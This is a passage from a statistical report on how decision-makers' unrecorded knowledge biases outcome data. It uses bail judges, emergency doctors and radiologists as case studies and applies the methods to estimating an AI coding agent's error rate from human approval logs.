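Suppose 12 of the 20 removed defendants missed court. That leaves 13 of the original 25 missed court dates, so the model's failure rate is 13%. The strict judge's failure rate at the same release rate was 16%. Because the two caseloads are alike on average, the model appears to assess risk better than the strict judge.

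Contraction works only if cases are assigned to judges almost at random and the judges differ in leniency. The most lenient judge must also have heard enough cases, since all the outcomes come from her caseload. The method can't evaluate a release rate higher than hers, because it can only remove people from the group she released.

The result still reflects the most lenient judge's private knowledge because the method never puts the ten people she jailed back into the pool. Suppose she jailed them for what she saw in court, their files were unremarkable, and eight of them would have missed their court dates. If a model working alone chose the 30 riskiest of all 100 defendants, it might include only four of her ten. It would then release the other six and, in their place, jail six more people from the group she released.

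Suppose five of the six people the model would release would miss court, and two of the six additional people it would jail had missed court. The model's true total is then 13 − 2 + 5 = 16, the same as the strict judge's. Contraction counted missed court dates that the lenient judge had prevented as if the model had prevented them. Its 13% figure was for a combined system, in which the lenient judge jails ten people first and the model then jails 20 more.

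The size of this error depends on how often the model would release someone whom the lenient judge jailed. In the example there are six such people, so the model's true total is between 11 and 17. With a judge who releases 98% of defendants, there could be at most two such people in every 100, and contraction would be nearly free of this error. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, reports that Ben-Michael and colleagues have since improved on the heuristics used for such evaluations with more statistically efficient methods, which they demonstrated in a criminal justice setting.

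An analyst could apply contraction to an approval log if proposals reached approvers at random, but only to test stricter rules. Removing the approval step is equivalent to approving every proposal. Even the most lenient approver rejects some, so the analyst would have to extrapolate to estimate the effect of removing it.

### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes this extrapolation for a large US city in the mid-Atlantic region. Judges there receive a report with two risk scores, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests, and a recommendation to release or detain. The scores come from a simple points system based on facts such as age, prior convictions and pending charges. Judges may override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the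 algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, which here includes missed court dates and new arrests.

A judge may override the algorithm because she prefers to release more or fewer people, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the same share. A judge who disagrees only about how many people to release would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

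Calculating the algorithm's misconduct rate requires outcomes for defendants whom the judges detained, so the researchers estimated it from differences between judges. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants she released, drew a straight line through the points and read its value at a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of 14.7% for the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

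With the two invented judges above, the same line would run through 22.9% misconduct at a 70% release rate and 27.8% at 90%, reaching about 30% at full release. The true figure is 33%, because the last ten defendants are much riskier than the trend suggests. The real court suits the method better because it has dozens of judges, with release rates from just above 70% to over 95%, so the line doesn't have to extend as far. The method depends on near-random assignment of defendants to judges. When Angelova and colleagues did not rely on it, and instead assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

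Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about six percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same two shares.

The result held up under several checks. With extrapolation only as far as the most lenient judge and bounds beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When each kind of misconduct was weighted by its social cost, the share was 91%. Judges who did well on accuracy also tended to do well on racial fairness, so a trade-off between the two is unlikely to explain why other judges did poorly.

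### Comparing judges with random release

Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with a rule that releases defendants at random. They estimate that 69% of judges did worse than this rule, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

In the bias identity, the direction of the bias depends on whether a judge does better or worse than random release. Releasing defendants at random gives a misconduct rate of 14.7%, the same as releasing everyone, whatever share goes free. A judge who does worse than random therefore releases defendants whose misconduct rate is higher than the rate for all defendants. Her records make defendants look more dangerous than they are, the reverse of the usual concern about approval logs. Defendants look safer than they are in the records of judges who do better than random.

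For the court as a whole, the misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants and an estimated 14.7% among all defendants. The bias identity implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. That figure is very imprecise because few defendants were detained, which multiplies any error in the 14.7% about sixfold. The 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the rate for all defendants could be a little above 15.9%. Still, the estimates make it unlikely that the rate among released defendants understates the overall rate by as much as in the approval example.

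Adjusting for the recorded recommendation widens the gap. Judges detained high-scoring defendants more often, and among released defendants, the misconduct rate was 14.8 points higher for high scorers than for low scorers. If detained defendants would have had the same misconduct rate as released ones with the same recommendation, the rate for all defendants would be about 16.7%, two points above the extrapolated rate. The judges' use of the recommendation therefore led them to detain riskier people, but whatever else influenced them seems to have had the opposite effect on average.

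### What the better judges appear to use

To study what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. Because the estimates for individual judges are noisy, they classified a judge as low-skill only if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct rates were 3.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's for low-skill judges and 1.5 points lower for high-skill judges.

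The two groups used the information in the algorithm almost identically, overriding it about equally often, at similar risk scores and for similar defendants. The researchers then repeated the predicted-judge test for each group. Low-skill judges did worse than a model of their own decisions, as the New York judges had, but high-skill judges did better than theirs, a difference that an average over all the judges would have hidden. The high-skill judges' result suggests that they had useful information the model lacked.

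That information probably comes more from the written report than from courtroom impressions. Judges in this city usually decide from the report before the hearing, which takes place by video, generally lasts less than five minutes and rarely includes a question to the defendant. The report contains details that the algorithm ignores, including the defendant's address, a fuller description of the charges, and warnings from a pretrial services officer.

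Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people whom the officer had flagged with an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though such factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, high-skill judges gave much more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while low-skill judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors.

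Low-skill judges also reacted to events that had little to do with the case before them. After a hearing for a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no detectable change. Such events can change a judge's decision without appearing in the defendant's file, but they are almost useless for predicting whether that defendant will return to court.

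When the researchers added the coded details from the reports to their model of each group's decisions, the model explained almost none of the high-skill judges' 1.5-point advantage. These judges may combine details in ways that the model missed, or use parts of the report that the researchers didn't code.

Bail judges may also change what defendants do after release. High-skill judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If such conditions prevent misconduct, part of these judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release is skill at setting conditions. A coding agent's approver does something similar when she allows a command only after telling the agent to make a backup. The log would then contain a safe action that would have been less safe without her.

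### Different amounts of confounding in one court

The judges in this court worked under the same law, with the same report and, on average, the same defendants, but an analyst would draw different conclusions from their records. The court's average misconduct rate was 15.9%, 2.4 points above the algorithm's rate of about 13.5%. On that basis, released defendants had a misconduct rate of roughly 17% under low-skill judges and roughly 12% under high-skill judges. The estimated rate for all defendants is 14.7%, so the low-skill judges' records overstate the risk by about two points and the high-skill judges' records understate it by nearly three.

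These figures are approximate, and luck probably exaggerates the contrast, because Angelova and colleagues grouped the judges by the same outcomes they then compared. But much of the difference persists over time. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they adjusted for statistical noise.

Leniency predicted a judge's skill poorly. Misconduct rates differed widely between judges with the same release rate, and didn't rise as judges released more people. This is evidence against the monotonicity assumption in the simple comparison of lenient and strict judges. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict skill either. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to belong to the high-skill group, but this estimate is uncertain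 because there were only 62 judges.

New York's judges may differ from each other too. In a later analysis of the same 758,027 decisions, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That figure is a minimum and concerns judges' use of recorded facts, while the 90% in the other city comes from comparing judges with an algorithm, so the two don't conflict.

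An organisation therefore can't measure the confounding in one approver's log and apply the result to a colleague's. If two teams used the same agent for the same work but only one had approvers like the high-skill judges, the teams could show the same misleading contrast as the database and build-script changes.

Finding out which approvers have useful knowledge takes a lot of data. The court had about 610 cases per judge and a misconduct rate near 15%, yet Angelova and colleagues found most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A software team with five approvers and a 2% error rate would need far more decisions from each approver, and would have to assign the agent's proposals to them at random.

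## Emergency doctors deciding whom to test for a heart attack

In the bail studies, researchers could learn about jailed defendants only by comparing judges. Hospital records provide additional evidence, because a heart attack that doctors didn't test for can still show up later as a cardiac arrest or a death.

Suppose a patient arrives in an emergency department with chest pain and nausea, which could come from a blocked coronary artery or from acid reflux. The doctor notices how pale he is, how he describes the pain and how he behaves, but the hospital's database holds only codes for past diagnoses, laboratory measurements and one main symptom. If the doctor orders a test for a blockage, the result goes into the database. If she doesn't, nobody learns what the test would have found. Testing corresponds to approval, and the doctor's impressions correspond to the approver's unrecorded knowledge.

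The bias is in the opposite direction, however, because doctors order tests for patients who look ill, whereas approvers allow actions that look safe. Among patients with the same record, the tested ones are probably sicker, so their results overstate the risk to the untested ones.

### Test results by predicted risk

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blockage in the coronary arteries in 2.9% of visits. Some patients had a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion. Others went straight to catheterisation, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the arteries and can open a blockage during the same procedure. The researchers counted a test as positive if it led to a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or open-heart surgery. The overall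 yield, meaning the share of tests that were positive, was 14.6%.

They then trained a machine-learning model to predict the yield using 16,405 facts about each patient, such as past diagnoses, laboratory results and the symptom noted on arrival. They left out everything that doctors learned later in the visit, including X-rays and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The table gives results for patients who were not in the training data. It divides the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk, and the last column applies the same cut-offs to all visits.

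| Predicted risk | Yield of testing | Cost per life-year saved | Share of visits with a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,000 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $319,000 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,000 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,000 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,000 | 38.3% |

At a common limit of $150,000 per life-year, 62% of the tests weren't worth their cost. Doctors' private knowledge can't explain this over-testing, because the finding is based on the results of tests they ordered. Something may have worried the doctors about the patients who appeared low-risk, but those patients seldom turned out to have a blockage that needed treatment.

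The bottom row also suggests under-testing, since doctors ordered no test in 62% of the highest-risk visits. Private knowledge could undermine this part of the argument, because the doctors may have seen that these patients were safe, and there are no test results to check their judgment against.

### How much the doctors knew

In an appendix, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) show what happens if an analyst uses tested patients' results to fill in the missing ones. The model predicts 2,797 positive tests among the untested visits, compared with the 255 that doctors found. If these predictions were right, doctors were missing 91.6% of heart attacks. Earlier research estimated that doctors missed between 2% and 11% of blockages, and that was before testing became widespread.

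The researchers could recover some of what the doctors knew, because 29% of visits included an ECG. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those whose ECG showed ST elevation, a warning sign of a heart attack, were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be tested, and the yield of their tests was 24.7 points higher. For a model that lacks the ECG, ST elevation is a hidden confounder that researchers can measure.

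Adding the ECG recordings to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients, and for every untested patient in the highest-risk group. The ECG may not explain the whole drop, because the new model was also trained on the later health of untested patients, and its inputs included whether the doctor had ordered a test. But a drop is what we would expect if doctors had been using the ECG to pick out the sicker patients. The model still did not include doctors' other observations, such as a patient's pallor and manner.

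### Heart trouble in untested patients

To check whether the untested patients had been in danger, Mullainathan and Obermeyer needed an outcome that didn't require the test. They counted three kinds of event in the 30 days after a visit: a heart attack diagnosed late and confirmed by a blood test, a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm, and death. They excluded untested patients whose doctors had found signs of heart damage during the visit.

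Decision rules in emergency medicine recommend testing a group of patients if more than 2% of them would otherwise have such an event. Among all untested patients, 1.1% had one, so most of them didn't need a test. In the two highest of ten risk groups, which together made up 0.9% of the untested, the rate was 8.3%. If doctors had left these patients untested because they could see the patients were safe, that rate should have been low.

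This is strong evidence that the high-risk untested patients were not safe as a group. It is weaker evidence about individuals, since more than nine in ten had no recorded event and doctors may have judged many of them correctly. It also doesn't show how many tests would have been positive, because an untreated blockage may cause no event within 30 days and some patients die of other causes. The paper's model assumes that events with other causes are equally common at every level of risk, but patients with a high predicted risk may well be sicker in other ways.

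Gaps in the records probably make the measured event rate too low. The researchers identified deaths from Social Security data, but they could see other events only if the patient came back to the same health system, and there is a large, unaffiliated hospital two blocks away.

A doctor may also have recognised the danger but known that the patient was too frail for invasive treatment. Not testing could then be right even if the patient later had a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for signs of this by comparing patients' ages. The untested patients they thought doctors should have tested were 58.5 years old on average, close to the tested patients' average of 57.8. Patients whose records showed a reason to avoid treatment were older, averaging 68.5.

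Doctors order an ECG for anyone they suspect of having a blockage, however frail. For the second check, the researchers therefore removed every patient who had an ECG, leaving those whose doctors had apparently not suspected a blockage. The event rate in the highest-risk quarter fell from 7.5% to 4.3%. When they instead removed patients who had a troponin test, a blood test for damage to heart muscle, it fell to 6.6%. The fall after removing ECG patients suggests that doctors had good reasons for leaving some people untested, but the remaining events suggest that they overlooked others.

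### Shifts that test more

The hospital's shifts allowed a comparison like the one between lenient and strict judges. Patients first meet a triage team, mostly nurses, whose impressions can influence whether the doctor orders a test. Patients seen by some teams are tested more often, and the team a patient meets depends on when he arrives. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients across 3,951 shifts, controlling for hour, day and season.

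On average, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts were no healthier afterwards. But among the highest-risk fifth, those on the highest-testing shifts were 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those on the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third. Extra testing shouldn't have saved lives if doctors on low-testing shifts had left only safe or untreatable patients untested.

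The comparison requires that shifts receive similar patients and affect their later health only through testing. Patients' age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease were similar across shifts. Tests on high-testing shifts also had about the yield the model predicted, which is some evidence that those shifts didn't receive patients who were sicker in unrecorded ways, though the yield estimate is imprecise.

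The size of the benefit is harder to accept than its direction. For patients with a predicted risk of 40%, dividing the estimated effect on deaths by the estimated effect on testing gives roughly one life saved for every five extra tests. The clinical trials used in the paper suggest a far smaller benefit, since treatment in them removes about a quarter of the harm from a blockage. Both estimates are uncertain, so chance may explain much of the discrepancy. The teams whose patients had more tests may also have been better at other parts of care.

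The shift comparison also leaves out patients whom no team would have tested. Even in the quarter of shifts with the highest testing rates, doctors tested patients in only 32% of the highest-risk visits. They may have had sound private reasons for leaving the rest untested, and this comparison cannot rule that out.

Because of this uncertainty, estimates of under-testing vary widely. If every shift tested the highest-risk fifth of patients as often as the high-testing shifts do, the hospital would perform 15.6% more tests. The upper estimate is 99.5% more, but it assumes that tests on untested patients would be as cost-effective as those on tested patients with the same predicted risk. The 91.6% figure relied on the same assumption, but the upper estimate still limits testing in each risk group to the rate on high-testing shifts. The NBER, an American economics research organisation, describes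 a planned randomised trial that would give more direct evidence by building an existing prediction model into emergency care and measuring its effects on decisions and health.

The doctors in this hospital seem to have had useful private knowledge while also misusing facts in the record. Patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. As in New York's bail courts, evidence that the decision-makers made mistakes doesn't rule out confounding by their private knowledge.

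### Using a known disease rate

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, estimate the risk of untested patients with a model that includes a term for what the record omits. In this report's notation, with T = 1 if the patient has a test, the version they apply to patients is:

r = X·β + U

P(Y = 1) = s(r)

P(T = 1) = s(αr + X·δ)

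Here r is the patient's risk score, and the function s turns any number into a probability. The unrecorded factor U affects both the disease and the decision to test because it is part of r. α measures how closely testing follows risk, and δ represents other influences on testing, such as an age-based screening policy.

The data alone can't determine these quantities, since nearly any level of disease among the untested would fit the data. Balachandar and colleagues therefore add two pieces of medical knowledge. The first is the prevalence, the share of the whole population that has the disease. The second, which they call the expertise constraint, is that some facts affect the decision to test only through the patient's risk. A woman's height, for example, may be related to her risk of breast cancer, but a doctor has no other reason to consider it when ordering a test.

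They applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and 3% of those went on to have a breast cancer diagnosis. From published statistics, the researchers set the prevalence at 2%. The weighted average behind the bias identity then shows what this implies for the untested:

0.02 = 0.51 × 0.03 + 0.49 × e₀,

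so e₀ is about 1%. Assuming that the untested women resembled the tested ones would have given 3%. The rest of the model estimates how the risk varies between women.

Without the prevalence, the model estimated that the risk of cancer rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. British women are not routinely invited for screening until they are 50, so the younger women who had mammograms were unusually likely to have cancer. Including the prevalence prevented the model from assigning such high risks to the many young women who had no test.

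Balachandar and colleagues also checked the model by withholding each woman's family history of breast cancer, which made it an unrecorded factor whose value they knew. The model's estimates of U partly recovered this information. Among the fifth of women with the highest estimates, 15.6% had a family history of breast cancer, compared with 7.5% in the lowest fifth.

For untested women, the researchers used breast cancer diagnoses at a later follow-up visit. Of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk, 4.1% had a diagnosis, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. This is weaker evidence than the deaths in the heart attack study, because only some women returned for the visit, and because doctors rarely diagnose breast cancer without a test, so the outcome still depends on someone deciding to test.

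The constraints help only if they are correct. A wrong prevalence, for example, would lead to wrong risk estimates for untested patients. Balachandar and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the model, that fixing one quantity at its true value doesn't on average make the estimates of the others less precise. Both constraints also made most estimates more accurate in simulations, but the simulated data came from the model itself.

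This limits what an agent evaluator can borrow, because the equivalent of prevalence is the unsupervised error rate, which the evaluator is trying to find. If a separate trial without approval has already measured that rate, the model could help identify which kinds of action carry the risk.

### Checking blocked actions afterwards

Later events in untested patients have a closer equivalent in agent evaluation. After an approver blocks an action, later events may show whether the action was needed or would have done harm. An evaluator who can observe these events has evidence about e₀, the error rate among rejected actions.

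In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, the approver rejected 1,000, of which 484 would have been errors. Suppose the evaluator picks 200 of the rejections at random and later events show which would have been errors. On average, about 97 of them would have been. Combined with the logged error rate, this gives a range of roughly 7.0% to 8.6% for the unsupervised error rate, which includes the true rate of 7.8%. A log of a million proposals gave a very precise estimate of 3.3%, less than half the true rate.

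Even an incomplete check can help. If later events revealed only half of the errors, for example because some patients went to a different hospital, the estimate would be about 5.4%. That is still too low, but much closer to the true rate than the estimate from the log alone. False alarms would push the estimate up, so the evaluator also needs to know how often the later event occurs when the action would have been harmless.

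An evaluator can check whether the deletion that the developer blocked because of the audit would have done harm. The rows are still in the table, and the database can record who reads them. If the auditors query those rows the following month, the deletion would have been an error. If nobody reads them by the end of the audit, it would probably have been harmless. The evaluator doesn't need to know what the developer heard in the meeting, though a query by someone who was merely browsing would be a false alarm.

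Now suppose the agent proposes to email an angry customer offering a partial refund, and the approver blocks the email because she knows the customer from earlier disputes. The customer never sees the offer, so we can't observe whether it would have calmed them or made things worse. If the customer leaves a month later, that shows only what happened without the email.

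## Two tests of what doctors know beyond the record

Mullainathan and Obermeyer could recover part of what the emergency doctors knew because some visits had left an ECG in the hospital's files. But evaluators usually have only the recorded facts, the decision and, in some cases, the outcome. To test whether a decision reflects information missing from the record, they can compare decisions about cases that look the same on paper. They can also run an experiment that gives some decision-makers a particular piece of information and withholds it from others.

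### Swapping decisions between matching cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, ask whether experts contribute anything that no algorithm trained on the recorded facts could supply. Let X be the recorded facts, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's judgement, which can be a forecast or a yes-or-no decision. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X.

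This is the unconfoundedness condition for an approval log, with the expert's judgement in place of the approval decision. Alur and colleagues assume that every outcome is known and that the judgement doesn't affect it.

An expert can use information an algorithm lacks and still predict less accurately, so comparing their accuracy would not settle whether she has such information. In an example from the paper, the outcome is X + U plus random noise. The algorithm sees only X and uses it as well as possible. The expert sees both X and U but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise of her own. Her mean squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, yet her forecasts contain information about U that the algorithm could never learn from X.

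The test detects such information in five steps:

1. Pair up cases whose records are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Calculate the expert's loss on these cases, for example the number of wrong decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgements and leave the records and outcomes alone. Then calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat the third step many times.
5. Find τ, the share of these shuffled datasets with a lower loss than the real one, breaking ties at random.

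If a doctor knows nothing relevant beyond the record, her choice of which of two patients with identical records to admit is unrelated to which of them gets worse. Swapping her decisions should then help as often as it hurts. A very small τ means that swapping nearly always makes her decisions worse, which is evidence that she could tell the patients apart.

Suppose an analyst has eight pairs of patients with identical records, and counts a decision as wrong if the doctor admits a patient who recovers or sends home one who gets worse:

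| Number of pairs | Admitted patient | Patient sent home | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Gets worse | Recovers | Two more wrong decisions |
| 1 | Recovers | Gets worse | Two fewer wrong decisions |
| 3 | Same decision for both patients, or same outcome | | None |

Only five pairs matter, and there are 32 equally likely ways to swap or not swap them. One of these lowers the number of wrong decisions, five leave it unchanged and 26 raise it. Counting ties as half, τ is 3.5/32, or 11%, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis at the usual 5% level. With ten times as many pairs in the same proportions, τ would be below one in 100,000.

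### Patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The emergency doctor decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. For X, the researchers used the nine facts that determine the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. These include blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient had fainted. They recorded an adverse outcome if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

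Doctors admitted 86% of patients, but only about 42% of all patients had an adverse outcome. Judged by that outcome, 55% of the doctors' decisions were correct. On accuracy alone, a simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 looks at least as good as the doctors. It would have been correct for 60% of patients, and would still have admitted 98% of those who had an adverse outcome, compared with the doctors' 99%.

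The pairing test nevertheless found that the doctors knew something the nine facts didn't reveal. The table gives the results for different numbers of pairs. The two records in each pair were identical, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row.

| Pairs | Swaps that remove errors | Swaps that add errors | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 1 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 2 | 21 | below 0.001 |
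| 1,000 | 2 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 4 | 66 | below 0.001 |

Among the 1,000 identical pairs, 44 had both different decisions and different outcomes. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. Choosing by coin flip would match that record less than once in ten billion attempts. The result doesn't depend on how much worse it is to send home a sick patient than to admit a healthy one, because swapping the two decisions in any of these pairs adds or removes one mistake of each kind.

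### What a rejection proves

Rejecting the null hypothesis means that no algorithm, however sophisticated, could reproduce everything in the doctors' decisions from these nine facts. The missing information may still have been in the hospital's files, because the test can only detect knowledge beyond the facts the analyst chose to match on. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score ignores them, and a doctor might learn about them from the patient, but many patients' electronic records would list them.

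The result also doesn't measure how much the doctors knew. In 956 of the 1,000 pairs, swapping the decisions made no difference, either because the doctors had treated both patients the same way or because both had the same outcome. These pairs provide no evidence for or against hidden knowledge.

Poor matching can produce a false rejection. If one patient's record looks worse than the other's, a doctor can pick the sicker patient from the record alone. Alur and colleagues show that the chance of wrongly rejecting a true null hypothesis at level α is at most

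α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1),

where L is the number of pairs and K the number of shuffled datasets. ε is the furthest that any pair's correct swap probability lies from one half, and it is zero when the records are identical. With 100 pairs, an ε of just 0.01 makes the middle term 0.63, so the guarantee is almost worthless. In a simulation with 500 cases and no hidden knowledge, the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis every time when it used all 250 possible pairs. The 1,000 identical pairs are therefore better evidence than the full 1,808.

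The remaining weakness is that admission may affect the outcome. Urgent treatment counts as an adverse outcome, and a patient must be in hospital to receive it. If a treated patient had gone home instead and the bleeding had stopped by itself, the study would have recorded no adverse outcome. Some of the 42 pairs may therefore reflect the effect of admission rather than a doctor's foresight. Good hospital care could also prevent deaths, which would make the doctors' decisions to admit look less accurate than they were.

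This problem is less serious because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and because the researchers could see when discharged patients returned to the same hospital system. The result is so lopsided that admission seems unlikely to explain all of it, but the study can't show how much it does explain.

### What a failure to reject leaves open

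If the test doesn't reject the null hypothesis, the doctors may still know a lot that isn't in the record. With the first 100 pairs of bleeding patients, τ was 0.061, so an analyst using the 5% level would have found no significant evidence of the knowledge that was clear with 500 pairs.

Alur and colleagues simulated pairs of identical cases in which exactly one case had the outcome, and an expert tried to pick it. The test needed about 25 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting her knowledge if she was right 75% of the time, and about 150 if she was right 60% of the time. In the hospital data, only 44 in 1,000 pairs had exactly one patient with the outcome, so finding 150 such pairs would take nearly 7,000 patients.

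The test is also one-sided, since it detects only knowledge that improves decisions. Suppose doctors act on a misleading impression and tend to admit the healthier of two matching patients. Their decisions would be related to the outcome, so the null hypothesis would be false, but most swaps would reduce the loss and τ would be close to 1. An analyst concerned about confounding in either direction should therefore check for very high values of τ as well as very low ones. Pooling people with good and bad judgement, like the bail judges, could hide confounding in both directions.

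However, the test can find knowledge that a comparison of accuracy would miss. The invented bail judge did worse than a model of her own decisions, but among defendants with a serious file, 45% of those she jailed would have missed court, compared with 32.5% of those she released. If an analyst knew all the outcomes and paired jailed with released defendants from this group, her decisions would be right for both in about 30% of pairs and wrong for both in about 18%. With enough pairs, the test would detect that difference despite the noise in her decisions.

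### Giving radiologists the patient's history

The pairing test can't identify what the doctors knew. An experiment can measure the value of a particular kind of information if researchers can provide or withhold it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals.

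The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough, but without a cough it is more likely to be blood, which raises the chance of cancer. The AI system, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays but had no access to patients' histories, so for the AI the history was unrecorded knowledge.

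Agarwal and colleagues used three designs because radiologists differ widely in skill and are expensive to recruit:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists each read 50 patients without the AI's predictions and then again with them. They had the history for half of the patients.

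For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability that various conditions were present. The main analysis covers two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

The researchers had no definitive diagnoses to compare these answers with. Many chest conditions have no conclusive test, and when there is one, whether a patient gets it often depends on what the radiologist recommends. The researchers therefore had five experienced chest specialists assess every patient using the X-ray and the history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. This gave every case a standard that didn't depend on the participants' decisions, but "accuracy" in the study means agreement with that panel.

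With the X-ray alone, the radiologists' probabilities were on average 0.226 away from the panel's verdict, which is coded as 0 or 1. The table shows how the additional information changed that distance, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Information | Change in distance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical history | −0.009 | 0.004 |
| AI predictions | +0.003 | 0.004 |
| Extra effect of having both | +0.001 | 0.005 |

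The history reduced the distance by 4%, a small but statistically significant improvement. The AI's predictions brought no improvement on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' answers did move about 18% closer to the AI's predictions. The predictions improved their answers when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and made their answers worse when it was uncertain.

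Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray. These findings concern an older image classifier, but the value of the history doesn't depend on the AI's age. CheXpert dates from 2019, and one of the study's two registrations, Agarwal's *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists a trial period of January to May 2022.

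### How secure the benefit of the history is

The benefit of the history remains clear in three of the six checks by Agarwal and colleagues, although they describe their results as robust to other ways of defining the correct diagnosis. In the other three, it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One of these limits the analysis to cases on which the panel gave a definite answer, another corrects for radiologists' tendency to report probabilities that are too high or too low, and the third takes its standard from other participants who saw only the X-ray.

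The last of these raises the most serious doubt. Having the history reduced the distance by 0.014 when the standard came from participants who had read the history, but increased it by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. Radiologists who read the history therefore moved closer to other people who had read it.

We would expect this if the history leads to better diagnoses, because readers without it would miss the same things. But we would also expect it if a doctor's note mentioning pneumonia led everyone who read it to see pneumonia, whether or not it was there. Without an independent diagnosis, the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. The 4% improvement is good evidence that the history changes radiologists' judgements in a consistent way, but weaker evidence that it makes them more correct.

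### Applying the pairing test to approvals

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the decision affects the outcome from tasks in which it doesn't. A radiologist's opinion doesn't change whether the patient already has pneumonia, but an approver's decision determines whether a command runs.

The pairing test is impossible with an ordinary approval log. A swap changes the loss only if the two actions had different decisions and different outcomes. But whenever the decisions differ, the approver has blocked one of the two actions, so its outcome is missing. Pairs of approved actions don't help, because swapping two identical decisions changes nothing.

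The evaluator therefore needs evidence about some blocked actions, for instance from later events. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals with the same record, 48.4% of the rejected actions and 3.3% of the approved ones would have been errors. Suppose the evaluator learns how 20 randomly chosen rejected actions would have turned out, and pairs each with an approved action. On average, the approver would be right about both actions in about nine pairs and wrong about both in fewer than one. If the approver is right about both in nine pairs and wrong about both in none, τ is about 0.001.

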